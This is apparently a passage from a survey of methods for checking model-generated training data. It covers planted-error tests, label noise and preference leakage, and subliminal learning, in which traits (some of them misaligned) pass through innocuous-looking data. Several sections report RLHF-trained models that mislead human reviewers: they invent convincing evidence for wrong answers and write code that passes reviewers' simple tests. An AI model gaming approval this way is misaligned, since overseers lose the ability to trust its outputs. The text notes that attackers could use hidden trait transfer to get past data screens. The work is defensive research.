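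Don-Yehiya and colleagues considered having people compare the revisions, but found this too difficult in a small trial. The answers were so long that annotators had trouble tracking small details, and the topics called for expertise in many fields. Even in the simpler task of checking whether a revision had fixed a known fault, the annotators, one of whom specialised in code and mathematics, marked 16 of 110 planted-error samples as unfamiliar. They also could not rule out that a revision had introduced new errors. The study therefore has no measure of human sensitivity to compare with the judge's, but people who spot-check long technical answers are likely to face the same difficulties.

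### Text degraded in steps

Planted faults can also vary in severity. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) uses this variation to test metrics, which are programs that score a text by comparing it with a reference. Developers use these scores to rank systems and filter outputs.

A model rewrote each reference text at one of six levels of damage, from 0, a harmless paraphrase, to 5, severe invention. A good metric should give lower scores to more damaged text. For metric $i$, with scores $s_i$ and damage levels $l$, the test result is

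$$r_i^{\text{syn}} = \rho(s_i, -l)$$

where $\rho$ is here a rank correlation, which is 1 when the metric puts the texts in exactly the right order. The researchers calculated a similar figure, $r_i^{\text{hum}}$, from human ratings of real system outputs. They then correlated the two sets of results across all the metrics. A high value of this "meta-correlation" means that planted damage and human ratings put the metrics in a similar order.

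For questions about Czech local knowledge, it reached 0.96 when Qwen 3 30B introduced the errors. For news summaries, it ranged from 0.04 with one model and prompt to 0.83 with another. For English–Czech translation, it was between 0.28 and 0.49. It was much higher for Czech–Ukrainian translation, at 0.79 to 0.95, but partly because one family of metrics discards most Cyrillic characters and would have ranked at the bottom in almost any test.

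Even a very high meta-correlation supports only the ranking of the metrics. In the Czech test, a simple word-matching metric had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings but only 0.13 with Qwen's damage levels. A better, character-matching metric had correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. The ranking was the same, but the planted damage made the weaker metric look almost useless. Similarly, a planted-error test might correctly identify the best of several reviewers and still give the wrong sensitivity for all of them.

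Eigler and colleagues warn that a test can be circular when the model that damages the text and the metric that scores it share an architecture or training data. They consider this critical mainly when the same model does both. Such a model may plant only the kinds of error it can also detect, leaving other kinds untested. None of their own metrics used a model that had damaged the text. The user-feedback study comes closer to the problem, since one Gemini model planted the errors and another judged the answers.

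### How training on approval can move the errors

A sensitivity figure can become inaccurate because the teacher's errors can change, especially if its training rewards answers that people approve of. In the usual method, people rate or compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their verdicts, and the teacher is trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This discourages errors that people notice but not errors they overlook.

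In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects human reviewers' ability to spot a model's wrong answers. The tasks had known right answers, so the researchers could tell when a reviewer accepted a wrong one without planting any errors. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own inputs. None of the reviewers knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

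| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and still made more mistakes.

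The programming task shows most clearly how errors can move to where reviewers don't look. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot study that people typically tried a program on two or three simple inputs, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test the reviewers wrote, while before training they typically failed the first one. Programs written after training also had more tangled code, which made them harder to check by reading, and fewer of the obvious mistakes that reviewers looked for first.

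On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise found that people evaluating model answers sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, and so missed factual errors.

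The effect on a spot check can be large. Suppose a teacher's output contains 100 obvious faults and 50 subtle ones per 1,000 items, and reviewers catch 80% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones. They flag 85 of the 150, a sensitivity of 57%. Now suppose training on approval changes the mix to 10 obvious faults and 90 subtle ones. Reviewers who are just as careful as before flag 17 of the 100, so the flag rate falls by four-fifths while the number of faults falls by only a third. A developer who divides the new flag rate by the old sensitivity would estimate about 30 faults per 1,000 items instead of 100.

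Wen and colleagues' figures may overstate how strongly ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the stories were cut so short in training that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories at all. The model often couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't check its answers against the story, so training could improve almost nothing but persuasiveness. The problem was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut off.

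Chandna and colleagues re-ran the story task with the general reward model. They used a newer model and gave both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern still did not return. They did not repeat the human study or re-run the other two settings. They do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

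People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but the conditions made this unusually likely. Similar conditions can arise without a bug in the code. If a teacher model's training includes questions too hard for both it and its raters, giving more convincing wrong answers may be the easiest way to get higher ratings. The resulting errors would then be concentrated in the difficult items, where spot checks are already weakest.

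### How planted errors differ from natural ones

A planted-error test measures how well a checker detects the faults that someone thought to plant, which may be easier to find than natural ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tests model reviewers with 145 errors inserted into scientific manuscripts. Some change a figure in the abstract, such as a 2.25-fold speedup to 2.5-fold, but leave the correct figure in the results. Another states that a model was trained and tested on the same data, while a later section still describes separate data. A careful reader can find these contradictions without knowing the subject. When researchers actually make such a mistake, or a teacher model has learned something false, the whole document may be consistent with the error.

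Models also tend to plant tidy errors, like the generated Java bugs in Keramati and colleagues' study. A reviewer who scored well on those bugs might do much worse on real students' programs.

Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were harder to catch and more severe than natural bugs that contractors had already reported. But the comparison could not include natural bugs that everyone had missed, which might be harder to catch than either group.

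A checker can also become better at finding planted errors than errors that arise naturally. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic mostly on inserted bugs, and it learned not to report many types of error that were rare among them. Wen and colleagues found a starker difference with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing gives 50%, at recognising bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On wrong programs from their own model, which they had not trained to mislead, it did little better than guessing.

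One way to make the test more realistic is to plant errors that the teacher has actually made, after confirming them with a proof checker, a full set of software tests or an expert with plenty of time. The planted errors would still exclude any that the confirmation method missed, and they would need updating whenever the teacher changed.

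## Training experiments on accuracy and shortcuts

Planted errors show how many faults a reviewer finds, but not how much harm the missed ones do. To measure that harm, researchers train a student model on the data and test it. The student's score reflects the effect of the whole dataset, including its variety, difficulty and pattern of errors. The score is informative only when compared with another, usually that of the same student trained on the same number of human examples.

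Human review and training experiments can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, collected answers to school mathematics problems from 30 teachers and kept only those with the right final answer. They then compared eight ways of choosing among the correct answers to each question. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, scored from 19.6% to 89.4% on the test problems, depending on the selection method. A reviewer who checked only final answers would have passed all eight training sets, although one who read the working might have found flaws in some.

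The best method favoured answers that the student model could learn with little change. The researchers estimated this from the student's predictions and internal activity. A reviewer can't judge it by reading the answer, because the same answer may suit one student and not another.

### Students that sounded like ChatGPT

In 2023, several open projects trained small models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that they had nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim with GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, Meta's early open model. Their broad dataset was mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online.

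About 70 crowdworkers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged roughly 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The crowdworkers were rating the students' outputs rather than spot-checking training data, but they had the same difficulty as people who check synthetic data, since they had to judge fluent answers on subjects they might not know.

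Tests of particular abilities gave different results. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Student | Before training on ChatGPT data | After broad conversations | After questions like those in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowdworkers without expertise or much time had mistaken confident, well-organised answers for accurate ones. The researchers had also removed coding prompts because crowdworkers could not judge them reliably, so the ratings could not have revealed weak coding.

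The drop from 17 to 10 may reflect the format of the answers rather than forgotten facts. The test requires an exact match with a short answer, and Gudibande and colleagues attribute such drops to the mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. The gain from 6,000 generated questions in the test's own format could also come partly from learning the format. Their largest dataset had 150 million tokens, against about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, so their pessimism about learning from a teacher is dated. Their finding about raters depends less on dataset size.

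### Replacing human examples with synthetic ones

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, replaced human examples with synthetic ones step by step, keeping the training set the same size. They used eight datasets in which a model must check a claim or answer a question from a given text. They generated the synthetic examples with GPT-3.5-Turbo, trained Llama3-8B on each mix, and tested it only on questions written by people.

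Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones lowered accuracy only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it a lot. For most of the datasets, Ashok and May looked more closely at training sets of 5,000 examples. Student models trained with 125 human examples (2.5% of the set) did reliably better than those trained on synthetic examples alone. The pattern also held with GPT-4 as the teacher and with a different student model.

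To put a value on human examples, they fitted a curve to the scores of students trained only on synthetic data:

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \log x$$

Here $x$ is the number of synthetic examples and $y$ is the score. If adding 200 human examples raises the score by $\Delta$, the synthetic dataset would have to be $e^{\Delta/a_1}$ times as large to match that gain. This meant more than 17,000 extra synthetic examples on one dataset and about 200,000 on another. Such figures become very large when the curve is nearly flat, because $a_1$ is then close to zero. Ashok and May advise against taking them literally.

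Part of the benefit may come from learning the habits of the people who wrote the test. The human question writers mostly asked about the beginning of a text, while the teacher spread its questions more evenly and copied more of the text's wording. A student could learn where the answers usually are and score better without understanding more. Ashok and May acknowledge that their human training and test examples came from the same sources. GPT-3.5 may also have been trained on most of the datasets, which could bias the results in the other direction.

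Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, found that student models trained on human film reviews classified sentiment much more accurately than those trained on synthetic data. When sorting new film reviews into five levels of sentiment, students trained on human reviews reached 58.1% accuracy, while those trained on the output of four teacher models reached 38.3% to 43.0%. The gap was similar on Yelp reviews, a source not used for the human training data, with scores of 57.1% and 37.6% to 44.1%. The teachers were small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and stronger ones might narrow the gap.

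Lago and colleagues also recorded how a student learned each example. For an example $x$ with label $y$, they averaged the probability that the student gave to the label at $T$ points during training:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y \mid x)$$

They also measured how much this probability varied. An example is easy if the probability stays high, hard if it stays low, and ambiguous if it varies a lot.

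Most of the synthetic sets for sentiment and emotion were easier than the human ones, as the generated reading questions had been. For parsing, where a model identifies the grammatical structure of a sentence, the synthetic data lacked easy examples. The teachers often produced invalid structures, and the researchers had to repair 28% of them on average. Prompts that asked for ambiguous examples, or showed the teacher some, had no consistent effect on difficulty.

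Easy human examples were still useful for training, but easy synthetic ones often were not. When Lago and colleagues kept only the third of the sentiment examples with the highest confidence, the student trained on human data reached 56.5% accuracy, while the one trained on data from Gemma 12B reached 19.9%, about the same as guessing among five classes. The low score may partly reflect a failed training run, since several other students in the study also scored close to 20%. An example may also be easy because it resembles the rest of the set, in which case it adds little.

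### A shortcut that did not get worse

A test of average accuracy can miss a student model that gets the right answers by using shortcuts. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) looked for this problem in natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A known shortcut is to answer "follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This gives the wrong answer for "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

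MultiNLI, a large collection of human-written sentence pairs, contains few pairs on which the shortcut fails, so a model can use it and still score well. HANS is a test designed to detect reliance on the shortcut. Zhang and Pavlick expected synthetic data to be less varied than human data and to reinforce the shortcut, which would raise a student model's score on MultiNLI and lower it on HANS.

The teacher and students were all versions of Llama-2-7B, so they were likely to share weaknesses. The researchers trained the teacher on MultiNLI to write new sentence pairs and used it to produce 1.8 million. They prepared six students, each already trained on between zero and 391,722 human examples. They then trained each student further on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 pairs that were either human-written, drawn at random from the teacher's output, or chosen to exaggerate the shortcut.

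The predicted pattern appeared clearly only in the student that had started with 20,000 human examples. The student that had started with all the human examples also lost accuracy on HANS, but its score fluctuated during training, so the result was inconclusive. Students with little earlier training gained about as much on MultiNLI from a large synthetic set as from a human one. On HANS, human data usually helped more or did less harm, but the difference was smaller than expected.

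The exaggerated dataset shows that the experiment could have detected a strong effect. In that dataset, every pair labelled "follows" fitted the shortcut and no other pair did. The accuracy of students trained on it fell towards zero on the HANS items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Ordinary synthetic data may have done much less damage because the teacher produced more counterexamples to the shortcut as well as more examples that support it. Based on Zhang and Pavlick's counts, a random synthetic set of 73,080 pairs would contain about 940 supporting examples and about 90 counterexamples, compared with about 400 and 45 in a human set of the same size. The evidence for the shortcut was therefore only slightly more one-sided in the synthetic data.

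This is good evidence that a model's output doesn't always deepen its weaknesses, but it concerns only one shortcut and one old model. The teacher had also learned to imitate that collection from hundreds of thousands of human examples, and this probably helped it preserve the proportions. A teacher working only from a prompt might not preserve them.

### Scattered and systematic label errors

The effect of wrong labels depends on their pattern as well as their number. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines random errors as those with no consistent direction and systematic errors as those that deviate from the right answer in a predictable way.

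At Intel, Khan and Misri (2026) compared random and systematic label errors in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They trained a small classifier that reads a message, such as a support request, and picks one of several listed answers. Qwen3.8-27B wrote 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test items. They replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones and left the test labels unchanged. For random errors, they chose any other option. For systematic errors, they always replaced a given label with the same wrong option, the one that classifiers trained on unaltered labels most often confused with it.

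| Labels replaced | Test accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | – |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | −0.2 |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | −3.4 |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | −8.7 |
| 20%, systematic | 79.4% | −7.4 |

Khan and Misri estimate that the full dataset with 20% random errors was as useful for training as about 1,100 correctly labelled examples, and with 20% systematic errors, about 455. They did only one training run on each altered dataset, so the exact figures are uncertain. At a 10% error rate, the 95% interval for the change is −1.7 to +1.4 points.

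A simple calculation explains most of the difference. Among examples with the same right answer, a student tends to learn the label that appears most often. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong and the errors spread evenly over $K$ options, the right label has a share of $1-p$ and each wrong one has $p/(K-1)$. With twelve options and 20% errors, the right label has 80% and each wrong one has 1.8%. The right label remains the most common until 11 in 12 labels are wrong. If all the errors go to one wrong option, the shares are 80% and 20%, and the right label remains the most common only until half the labels are wrong. Well before that, the student may begin to misclassify messages that were already close to the border between the two options.

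A teacher's errors can be even more concentrated. Suppose 2% of the messages are sarcastic complaints and the teacher labels all of them as praise. The overall error rate is only 2%, but the student has no correctly labeled sarcastic messages to learn from. More data from the same teacher would repeat the error.

This limits what a fault rate from a spot check can predict. With 10% random errors, a sample of 200 from Khan and Misri's dataset would contain about 19 wrong labels, and reviewers would probably reject data that trained the student almost as well as the original. With the sarcastic complaints, they would find about 4 wrong labels, the same number as in the FormalRx check, and might approve the data. Recording the kind of each fault, as the annotators did for the Java programs, would help distinguish the two cases.

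*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) studied real errors made by teacher models. The task was to find names in text and classify what each one refers to. The scores below, all from tests with clean labels, are F1, which combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

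| Dataset | Student given correct labels | Student given the teacher's labels | Teacher itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |

The student could do much better with clean labels, but with the teacher's labels it stayed close to the teacher's level. It also tended to fail in the same places as the teacher. The teacher had also made a mistake in 78.9% of the places where the student missed a name and 81.1% of those where the student marked a name's beginning or end wrongly, but in only 55.1% of those where the student gave a name the wrong type.

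Some names are hard for any model, so this overlap doesn't prove that the student learned all these errors from the teacher. A test on NoiseBench gives stronger evidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues left the wrongly labelled words out of training, and the student then scored almost as high as it did with clean labels. But they needed the clean labels to know which words to leave out. Methods that guessed which labels were wrong recovered only 0.8 to 2.0 points on average.

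### Tests that share the teacher's faults

In these name-finding experiments, the losses were visible because the test labels did not come from the teacher. If the teacher also labels the test, any teacher errors that the student copies are scored as correct.

Suppose a teacher mislabels one kind of message, which makes up 5% of the total, and two students each get 90% of the other messages right. The first student learned from the teacher's labels and repeats its error every time. The second learned from correct labels and gets that 5% right. Their true accuracies are 85.5% and 90.5%, respectively. A test labelled by the teacher would reverse these scores, so a developer relying on it would choose the worse student.

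Khan and Misri's test had this weakness. The same model wrote the training and test items and then checked them by answering each question again without seeing the intended answer. As with FormalRx, any error it made both times stayed in. To estimate how many errors remained, they had a model from another family label the test, and it disagreed on 37 of the 1,065 items. On questions with several listed options, the disagreements leaned towards the confusable option used for the systematic errors, but there were only 33 such disagreements.

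The student's accuracy falls by only about one point, to roughly 86%, when it is scored against the second model's labels. This is reassuring about the labels to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. But a second set of labels does not make the messages more realistic. Khan and Misri expect their results to overstate performance on real customer messages, because generated messages with the same answer resemble each other.

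Model-written text can affect a test's results even when the labels are right. *SHELF* (2026), a model-written benchmark for library-catalogue tasks, notes that search models tend to rank model-written text above equivalent human text, which may distort the benchmark's own results by an unknown amount. It also cites evidence that model-written tests based on real documents can rank models in the same order as human-made tests.

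A model that grades the answers can also introduce a shared preference. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. For each pair of teachers, the researchers measured how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average under both, as a percentage of that average. If each student won 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score would be (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

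For GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was 23.6% with one type of student and 27.9% with another. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. A score near zero could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that both judges had the same preferences, in which case both could still overrate answers with the same faults. Li and colleagues found that the bias grew as the teacher's data made up more of the training set.

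*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) found no consistent evidence that Claude favours students trained on more Claude data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both judged the answers of two student models trained on data written by Claude. If Claude had this preference, the gap between the judges should have widened as the training set grew from 1,000 examples to its full size. There was no measure on which it widened for both students. However, this comparison would not detect a preference that was already present after 1,000 examples.

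Developers can avoid most of these problems by testing students on questions from real users, with answers established independently of the teacher. Small effects will still be hard to see. In Khan and Misri's study, random variation in training alone produced a 2.3-point difference between two students trained on the same 564 examples. That was larger than the estimated loss in score from the label errors suggested by the second model's disagreements. The scores also don't identify the faulty items, so people still have to find and correct them. Even an independent test measures only what its questions cover, so a student could pass it after acquiring a trait from its teacher that has nothing to do with the task.

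## Training experiments on inherited traits

Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced subliminal learning in 2025. They showed that a student model came to favour owls after training on lists of numbers written by a teacher model that favoured owls. The effect also occurred with computer code and written-out reasoning, and students could inherit misaligned behaviour as well as harmless preferences. Papers from 2026 explain much of how the effect works but give conflicting accounts of when it occurs.

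### How a preference travels through numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow the standard procedure. In a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), they tell the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue short sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest. The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher's underlying model, and they fine-tune it on these replies without the system prompt. Finally, they ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

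Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. The students named the cat as their favourite animal 87% of the time with one fine-tuning method, but only 3% of the time with another.

Traits can also pass through other kinds of data. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, passed on animal preferences through lists of names, minerals and musical instruments, answers to common-sense questions, and summaries of news stories. They first used word lists and GPT-4.1 to remove references to the animal. The results varied greatly by animal. With news summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, while a preference for giraffes did not pass at all.

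Reviewers can't find the trait by reading the number sequences more closely, because every row is a proper answer to its prompt and the trait is not part of any row's meaning. The teacher picks some numbers more or less often than the same model would without the system prompt. Suppose the liking for cats raises the frequency of one number from 1.0% to 1.1%. A reviewer who read 200 rows of ten numbers would see it about 22 times instead of 20, and chance alone typically moves that count by four or five. Over 10,000 rows, the count would be about 1,100 instead of 1,000, which software could detect. But the developer would need output from the model without the system prompt for comparison, and the count would not show that the trait involved cats.

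Models that read the data do no better than human reviewers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues tried using model judges and putting hundreds or thousands of the examples into a model's prompt, but neither method identified the trait.

Reading the data can help when the teacher model writes ordinary prose. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference for a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions, and a filter removes the answers that refer to that subject. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that people and models can often still spot traces of the preference in the remaining answers.

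### What carries the trait

Some researchers have looked in particular tokens for the signal that carries a trait from teacher to student. Zur and colleagues found in 2025 that making a model favour "owl" also made it more likely to write "087", and that putting "087" in the prompt could make it favour owls. They called such tokens entangled. Schrodi and colleagues then showed that the trait still passes to the student when the training uses no entangled tokens. They traced most of the signal to rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. When they left these positions out of the training, the transfer mostly disappeared. A developer can find these positions only by comparing teachers whose preferences are already known.

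Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe what happens inside the models. As a model reads, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers measured how the teacher's system prompt shifts these on average:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here $h(s, x)$ stands for the activations when the model reads system prompt $s$ followed by request $x$. The result is a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. Removing the corresponding direction from a trained student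 reduced its acquired preference by more than half.

This account also predicts which traits a student will acquire. The researchers added the vectors for 16 animals directly to an untrained model, and the results correlated with those of subliminal learning at 0.75. The four animals whose vectors had no effect (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not pass to students either. The account explains why teacher and student usually need the same base model, because different models represent the same ideas with different directions.

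Hadley and Gultepe's results only partly fit this account. They gave some teachers a preference by adding a steering vector and others by using a system prompt. Students of the steered teachers copied the vector, even at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of the prompted teachers acquired the preference without copying the vector, and a single vector trained on the prompted teachers' numbers did not reliably reproduce the preference. The two teams' results may conflict less than they appear to, because the teams mostly used different models and Hadley and Gultepe derived their vectors from questions about each animal instead of from the teacher's system prompt. Still, a single direction may not fully explain the effect in every model.

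Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the link between an animal and its numbers is meaningful or an accident of the model's weights. If it is meaningful, a clever reader could hope to decode the data. For example, a cat lover might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. The researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the links were meaningful, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. Accidental links can therefore carry a trait, although this does not prove that they account for most of the effect in a normal model. The researchers tried only one version of the test, on a small number of animals.

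Even accidental links seem to preserve some likeness between traits. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much a teacher with trait $z$ raised a student's probability of giving any answer $z'$:

$$SL(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_q \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}$$

In one case, a teacher that liked emerald raised "green" more than "emerald" in its student. Across 900 tests with colours, animals and cities, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait in 678 (75.3%), and a closely related answer did in 508. Measuring gains on a logarithmic scale favours answers that were initially rare, but the finding also held for the final probabilities. Students also tended to gain a trait more if it would have changed a teacher's choice of numbers in a similar way to the actual teacher's trait. This correlation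 was 0.63 for colours and 0.36 for animals.

A student may also inherit a topic without the teacher's attitude to it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compares students of teachers that loved cats with students of teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, the students named a cat in 42% and 39% of answers respectively, compared with 8% for the original model. Attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. Traits can also appear in tasks unlike the training data. When a student interpreted the prompts for an image generator, the generator drew the student's favourite animal more often. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the share of images showing cats rose by 8.9 percentage points.

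### Is it an artefact of one fine-tuning method?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each matrix of original weights $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + c\,BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow, $c$ is a constant, and the rank is the number of independent directions the correction can have. In June 2026, Nief and colleagues reported that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at higher ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. They concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile artefact of LoRA.

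Feng and colleagues overturned the main part of this argument in November. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly once they used 500,000 different examples, but repeating 10,000 examples 40 times was much less effective.

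Researchers have suggested that a general liking for cats is a simpler change for a model to learn than memorising thousands of sequences. Large, varied datasets and methods that restrict how much a model can change both favour the simpler solution. Some real synthetic datasets contain more than 500,000 examples, so full fine-tuning doesn't guarantee safety. The same data can have almost no effect under one training set-up and a strong effect under another, so inspecting the data alone couldn't show whether a model will acquire the trait, even if the inspection found the signal.

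Nief and colleagues' other finding has held up better. They fine-tuned students under three system prompts and tested each student under all three. One prompt identified the model as Qwen, one identified it as ChatGPT, and one was empty. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf when they were fine-tuned with rank-32 LoRA.

| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with empty prompt |
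|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The preference was strong only when a named identity in training matched the one in the test. Subliminal learning probably explains little of the 19.9% in the top row, because the student trained with an empty prompt scored almost the same when tested as ChatGPT. Feng and colleagues tested their students under the same default system prompt they had used in training, so their results don't show whether larger datasets would make the trait persist under a different prompt.

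This dependence is only partly reassuring, because a company may well train and deploy a model under the same system prompt. Nief and colleagues also found that, with an empty prompt, the preference can become tied to the markers that separate conversation turns, which appear in every chat. A developer who tested a student under a different prompt from the one its users had could miss the trait entirely. The wording of the test also matters. Feng and colleagues found that many students replied "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a story or everyday advice.

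Hadley and Gultepe warn that attackers could also exploit the effect, since data built to pass a screen can still change a student's behaviour.

### STIFLE: finding a trait without knowing what it is

All these tests look for a trait that the researchers chose. A developer worried about a teacher usually doesn't know which trait to look for. In October 2026, Egan and colleagues proposed a method for this situation called STIFLE. It assumes that a teacher's trait affects everything the teacher writes in much the same way, while the skills a student needs vary from task to task.

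The developer has one teacher produce $m$ datasets for different tasks and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones gives an update $\Delta_j$ for each dataset. The next step is to calculate the average update and a matrix that records how the updates vary around it:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Delta_j, \qquad S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\Delta_j - \bar{\Delta})(\Delta_j - \bar{\Delta})^{\top}$$

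The average contains the trait, but usually contains much more of the skills that the datasets teach. STIFLE therefore gives less weight to the directions in which the updates disagree:

$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}\rVert}$$

An example with one trait and one skill shows why this works. The numbers for each dataset measure how far its update moves the weights in each direction.

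| | Trait | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0.9 | 2 |
| Dataset B | 1.1 | 2 |
| Dataset C | 0.9 | 10 |
| Dataset D | 1.1 | 10 |
| Mean | 1 | 6 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 16 |
| Mean divided by variance | 100 | 0.375 |

The average update lies mostly along the skill direction, but the estimate lies almost entirely along the trait direction. In this example the trait and the skill vary independently, so multiplying by $S^{-1}$ divides the mean of each by its variance. A real model has far more weights than there are datasets, so $S$ has no ordinary inverse, and the method works only within the few directions that the updates span.

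Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the trait under three assumptions. The trait must appear in every update, and much more evenly than any skill. Its strength must not rise and fall with the strength of any skill, which means that the student doesn't need the trait to do the tasks. And the peculiarities of single datasets must cancel out in the average. If a direction's inconsistency $\rho$ is its variance divided by its squared mean, the share of the estimate that points away from the trait is at most about

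$$\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{trait}}}{\rho_{\text{skill}}}\right)^2$$

In the example the two inconsistencies are 0.01 and 0.44, so the limit is about 0.05%.

The researchers tested STIFLE with teachers that loved particular animals, on ten kinds of data. For each kind, they calculated the direction from the other nine and subtracted it from the student's update $\Delta$:

$$\theta(k) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - k\,\langle \Delta, \hat{u}\rangle\,\hat{u}$$

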